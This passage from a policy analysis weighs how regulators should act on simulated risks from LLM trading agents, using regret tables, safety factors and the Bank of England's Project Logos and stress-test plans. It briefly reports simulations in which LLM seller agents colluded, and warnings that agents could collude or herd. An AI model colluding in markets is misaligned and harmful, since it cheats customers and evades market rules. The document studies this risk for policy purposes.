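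One way to compare measures is by regret, which is how much worse a measure turns out than the best choice under the same model. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each measure plus the losses it fails to prevent, in millions of pounds. It also includes a narrower limit on only the largest agents, which costs £3 million and prevents 20% of the loss.

| Measure | If the probability is 0.5% | If it is 3% | If it is 10% | Largest regret |
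|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Limit all agents | 13.5 | 31 | 80 | 8.5 |
| Limit the largest agents | 7 | 27 | 83 | 3 |

The narrower limit is never more than £3 million worse than the best choice, and it is worse than the full limit only if the probability is above 7%. The regulator could impose the narrower limit now, look for evidence of a higher probability by asking the agents' owners which LLMs and selling limits they use, and extend the limit if most of them use the same ones.

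This method still depends on which models are in the set. Adding a model that puts the probability at 50% would make the full limit the measure whose largest regret is smallest, even if hardly anyone believed that model.

*Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) proposes matching confidence to stakes, and applies the idea to insurers who price hurricane cover using models that disagree. The decision-maker sets out nested ranges of probability, with little confidence that the true probability lies in the narrowest range and more confidence in each wider one. When the stakes are higher, she requires more confidence and so has to consider a wider range.

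Suppose the best-tested models of the crash give probabilities of 4% to 6%, and all the credible ones give 0.5% to 10%. For a three-month trial of the full limit on a few shares, the regulator could use the narrow range. All of it is above 3.3%, so she should run the trial. For a permanent rule she should use the wide range, and the answer then depends on her decision criterion. If she requires the limit to pay for itself under every model, she rejects it. If she picks the option with the least bad worst case, she adopts it, because at 10% doing nothing costs £100 million and the limit costs £80 million. Both criteria are cautious, the first about imposing costs and the second about crashes, so she should commit to one before she sees the results.

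The approach gives her a reason to ask for less evidence before a trial than before a permanent law. It doesn't determine how much confidence a given decision requires, which remains a judgement.

### What safety factors can and cannot do

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler way to allow for doubt, which is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. Engineers can base such factors on long experience of how often structures fail, but nobody has that experience with groups of AI agents, so a factor of five, say, is a guess.

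Multiplying a simulated rate of zero by the factor still gives zero, so a tester who has seen no failures must apply the factor to the upper bound on the rate. Getting that bound low enough can take a very large number of runs. Suppose each run represents one year of trading. To show that even the £1 million version of the limit isn't worth its cost, the tester needs five times the upper bound to be below 0.33%, which takes about 4,500 runs without a failure. With 100 agents that each make one decision a day, that is more than 110 million LLM decisions.

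No factor can correct for a mechanism that the simulation leaves out, such as a shared selling limit.

A safety factor raises the estimated failure rate, so it is useful for testing a firm's claim that its agents are safe, because it makes the claim harder to support. It is unsuitable when a regulator wants to use a high simulated rate to justify a costly rule, because it would overstate the case for the rule. For example, three of Huang and colleagues' five runs with patient sellers ended in collusion. Multiplying that 60% rate by a safety factor of five would give an impossible 300%. The rate in real markets is probably lower than 60%, because the researchers chose those conditions to bring out the failure.

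A more useful calculation is how much higher the real rate would have to be than the simulated rate to change the decision. If the simulated rate is 0.5% and the threshold for action is 3.3%, the real rate would have to be nearly seven times the simulated one. If the simulated rate is 3%, the real rate would have to be only about a tenth higher. People who know the market can then debate whether an error of that size is plausible.

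### Why acting early can be right

The best argument for acting without a precedent is that waiting can cost more than a false alarm. In the example, the full limit costs £10 million a year and would save £300 million in a crash, so 30 years of unnecessary limits would cost as much as being without the limit in one crash.

A precedent may also come too late to help. The German petrol study appeared in a journal seven years after stations began using pricing software. By the time a crash happens, firms may have rebuilt their businesses around the agents, which would make a limit more expensive to impose. The first crash would also be a single observation, possibly of agents that firms have since replaced.

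Waiting for better evidence is still worthwhile if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose the probability of a crash is 10% if most agents share a selling limit and 0.5% if they don't, and the regulator thinks the two cases are equally likely. The full limit then saves an average of £15.75 million a year, or £5.75 million after its cost. If a survey told her which case was true, she would impose the limit only in the dangerous one, and the average gain would rise to £10 million a year. Waiting a year for the survey therefore costs her £5.75 million and gains her £4.25 million in each later year. She can avoid the loss by imposing the limit while the survey runs, if she can remove it afterwards.

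Removing the limit may be difficult. Firms adapt to rules, and officials who lift a limit will be blamed if a crash follows. If the limit works, there is no crash, so nobody can tell whether it prevented one or was never needed. The regulator can give the limit an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new decision. She can also apply it to a random half of the shares and compare how selling spreads from agent to agent in the two groups on ordinary bad days. That would show how the limit affects small falls, but not how it would affect a crash.

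### Why waiting can be right

Some simulations of failures that had never occurred have been badly wrong, including the predicted effect of Kuwait's oil fires on the global climate and the versions of the lockdown model that forecast a halving of the British economy. A government that acted on either result would have imposed burdens to prevent something that was not going to happen.

Simulations can also serve the interests of whoever pays for them. A large trading firm might welcome an expensive licensing rule that its smaller rivals can't afford, and a company that sells monitoring software gains from alarm about agents. A firm that wants to avoid rules can just as easily fund a simulation whose parameter ranges leave out the conditions that cause a crash. Outsiders will find either kind of bias harder to notice when there is no record of real failures to check the results against.

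Numbers such as the 5.25% above also look more exact than they are. *Escape from Model-Land* (Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean the world inside a simulation, where the model's assumptions are true. A probability calculated there describes the model and may not hold in the real world. The paper gives two ways to connect such results to reality. One is to test the model's predictions against real outcomes repeatedly, as weather forecasters do, which is impossible for a crash that has never happened. The other is for experts to judge how far the results apply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013 with the range that covered the middle 90% of its models' warming projections. It judged that actual warming was only "likely" to fall within that range, meaning a chance of at least 66%.

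This is good advice, but it doesn't always favour waiting. Suppose experts think there is a two in three chance that the true probability of a crash is between 0.5% and 10%, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be zero or 30%. If the average within the range is 5.25%, the overall average is 8.5%, so allowing for the models being wrong has raised the estimate. The 8.5% is no more exact than the 5.25%, because the 30% is itself a guess, but the regulator can't assume that an unreliable model overestimates the risk.

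A small simulated risk can justify a measure that is cheap and easy to undo. The model's lack of validation is a weak objection to such a measure, but a much stronger one to an expensive, permanent rule.

### Who pays for each mistake

A false alarm mostly hurts the agents' owners and their customers, who know they are affected and can complain. A missed crash hurts savers and borrowers who may never have heard of the agents and had no say in their use.

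This difference affects what firms will do voluntarily. Suppose fifty firms run the trading agents and split the £10 million cost of the full limit equally, paying £0.2 million each. Together they would bear a fifth of the loss from a crash, or £4 million each, and everyone else would bear the rest. If all fifty adopted the limit, each would save £1.2 million in a crash, so the firms' threshold is about 17%, compared with 3.3% for society. If the probability of a crash is between those two figures, the limit is worth having but the firms would oppose it.

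A firm acting alone has even less reason to hold back. If its restraint produced a fiftieth of the benefit, the firm would save £24,000 in a crash at a cost of £200,000 a year, so it would not hold back even if a crash were certain.

The Bank of England has made the same argument in general terms. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, thought that firms' private incentives to use AI agents might not reflect wider costs, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements. It also noted that firms were still holding back from using advanced AI for their most important decisions because they considered it too hard to interpret and predict. That caution protects the public only until firms change their minds, and the committee expected that adoption could then speed up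 considerably.

### How the Bank of England has responded

The Bank has had to decide what to do about trading agents before they have caused a crash. In October 2025, Les Commons reported for MNI in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, had told Parliament's Treasury Committee he saw no current threat to the financial system from AI. Hall described the Bank's job as monitoring whether the use of AI was growing as expected and asking "are we wrong?"

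The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. A stress test estimates how firms would cope with an imagined shock. It doesn't require an estimate of the shock's probability, so it suits a failure that has never occurred, but someone has to decide that the shock is plausible enough to test.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April, Breeden (2026) rejected the criticism and listed surveys, discussions with firms and analysis of AI scenarios. She also wrote that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations to learn when trading agents might herd (act alike) and worsen a crisis. The letter contains no results. The case for the simulations rested on reasoning that similar agents may react in similar ways, and on the Financial Policy Committee's view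 that risks were low but likely to grow. When MPs published the letter, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described this work as testing the risks. Breeden had claimed only that the Bank was developing methods for studying them.

The simulation project launched publicly in June. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, are building a simulated market in which LLM agents manage portfolios (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). They will compare the agents' choices with those of managers that follow written rules. The BIS also plans to study what makes the agents act alike, whether stress amplifies this, and what might reduce it.

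Comparing LLM agents with agents that follow written rules is sensible because it can show whether herding comes from the LLMs or from the market. The project's stated aims are to study mechanisms, conditions and remedies, not to estimate how likely a crash is. The public descriptions do not mention checking the simulated managers against the records of real ones. Without that check, the project could show that LLM agents can herd, but not that the agents firms use would herd.

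The Bank does not appear to have published any findings from the project yet, so regulators cannot cite its results to justify a rule. On 27 November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described the project as work in progress.

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) went further than her letter, asking whether markets might need kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and whether designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives. Her reasons were the speed of AI progress and the possibility that agents would respond alike to the same triggers. She acknowledged that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

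Press coverage was again firmer than the speech itself. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, reported that the Bank had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation. Breeden had said that regulators must keep asking whether existing rules are enough, and that more sophisticated ones may be needed.

A kill switch would need its own testing. Like a trading halt, it is meant to limit the damage regardless of what started the selling, but trading agents may also place many of the buy orders, which the switch would remove. Suppose twenty people want to sell, and each sale lowers the price by 0.1% of its starting value while the agents are trading and by 0.2% once the switch has turned them off. The switch would then double the fall from 2% to 4%. Project Logos could test this if its market includes buyers who depend on agents.

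#### What the autumn plans cover

In October, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of AI in finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

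These figures support the Bank's view that the most dangerous uses are still rare, but they cover only the firms that answered. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, and a count of firms does not show how much they trade. Two very large firms whose agents share an LLM could matter more than fifty small ones. To assess the crash in the example, the Bank would need to know how much agents trade without approval, which LLMs they use, and at what point they sell.

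*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by mid-November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. The Financial Policy Committee was more measured that month. Business Quarter reports that it still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

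Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also include a scenario based on the most capable AI models in its 2027 test of firms' resilience. The scenario concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services, not herding. A separate exercise in December 2026 was to examine how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents. The evidence supporting these plans is much better than the evidence for a crash caused by trading agents. AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems, and 88% of the firms in the Bank and FCA's research expected AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Khaleej Times reports that the Bank and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which would help after an outage from any cause.

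The Bank may test for herding later. Its system-wide exploratory scenario examines how banks, funds and other investors respond to the same shock and then to one another. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), by Bloomberg journalists in Claims Journal, reported that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next round. It cited unnamed sources, one of whom said that the Bank had made no decision.

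Such an exercise could give the Bank evidence that Project Logos cannot provide. Real firms would say what they would do, and could run their actual trading agents on the scenario and submit the resulting orders. The Bank could then see how many agents sell at the same point, without guessing their prompts or LLMs. It would still have to estimate how far those sales would move the price.

#### Is "wait and see" a fair description?

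The Treasury Committee's phrase understates the work under way, but it is accurate about protection. Up to late November 2026, the Bank had responded to the risk of herding with research, surveys and warnings, none of which would stop a crash. That response is reasonable given the evidence, since few agents trade on their own authority and no simulation results have been published.

The weakness in the Bank's position is that nobody outside it can tell what would change its mind. Breeden wrote in April that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified", but she didn't say in her letter or her speech what finding would justify action. The Bank could commit in advance, for example to a trial limit on selling speed once agents with authority to trade account for a tenth of the volume in any major market, or once half of them run on the same LLM. It might choose the wrong figures, but it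 could correct them openly. Without figures, it can always find a reason to wait for more evidence, and critics can always accuse it of doing so.

Better reporting would help it notice when such a point is near. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will cover serious AI failures and near misses. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also asked for more extensive testing of AI models and better incident reporting, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. Near misses are the closest thing to a record of a failure that has never occurred. If an exchange learns that thirty agents sold within the same second on a day when the price recovered, it has found a partial precedent for a crash.

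### Match the action to the evidence

A claim that a failure is possible can justify research, but a permanent rule needs evidence about the mechanism, the conditions and the remedy. The table sets out what each kind of action requires. A regulator can ask for less evidence when the measure imposes very little burden or the loss would be catastrophic, and should ask for more when the burden falls on people who gain nothing from it.

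| Action | Evidence that can justify it | Example for trading agents | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research | One run with the failure, no programming error behind it, and a reason to think the real system could have the same features | Repeat the simulated crash with other LLMs and with written rules | A fact about the real market rules the failure out |
| Data collection | Sensitivity analysis or rival models show that the outcome depends on something nobody has recorded | Require firms to disclose their agents' LLMs and selling limits | The answers show that the dangerous condition is absent and unlikely to develop |
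| Reversible limits | Evidence from outside the simulation for the main links, and a saving above the cost under the best-tested models | Limit selling speed for six months on half of the shares, chosen at random | The expiry date arrives without new evidence, or the limit makes falls worse |
| Lasting rules | Independent models agree, trials or partial precedents show that the remedy works, and the saving exceeds the cost under nearly all credible models | Make the speed limit permanent across the market | A scheduled review finds that agents or markets have changed |
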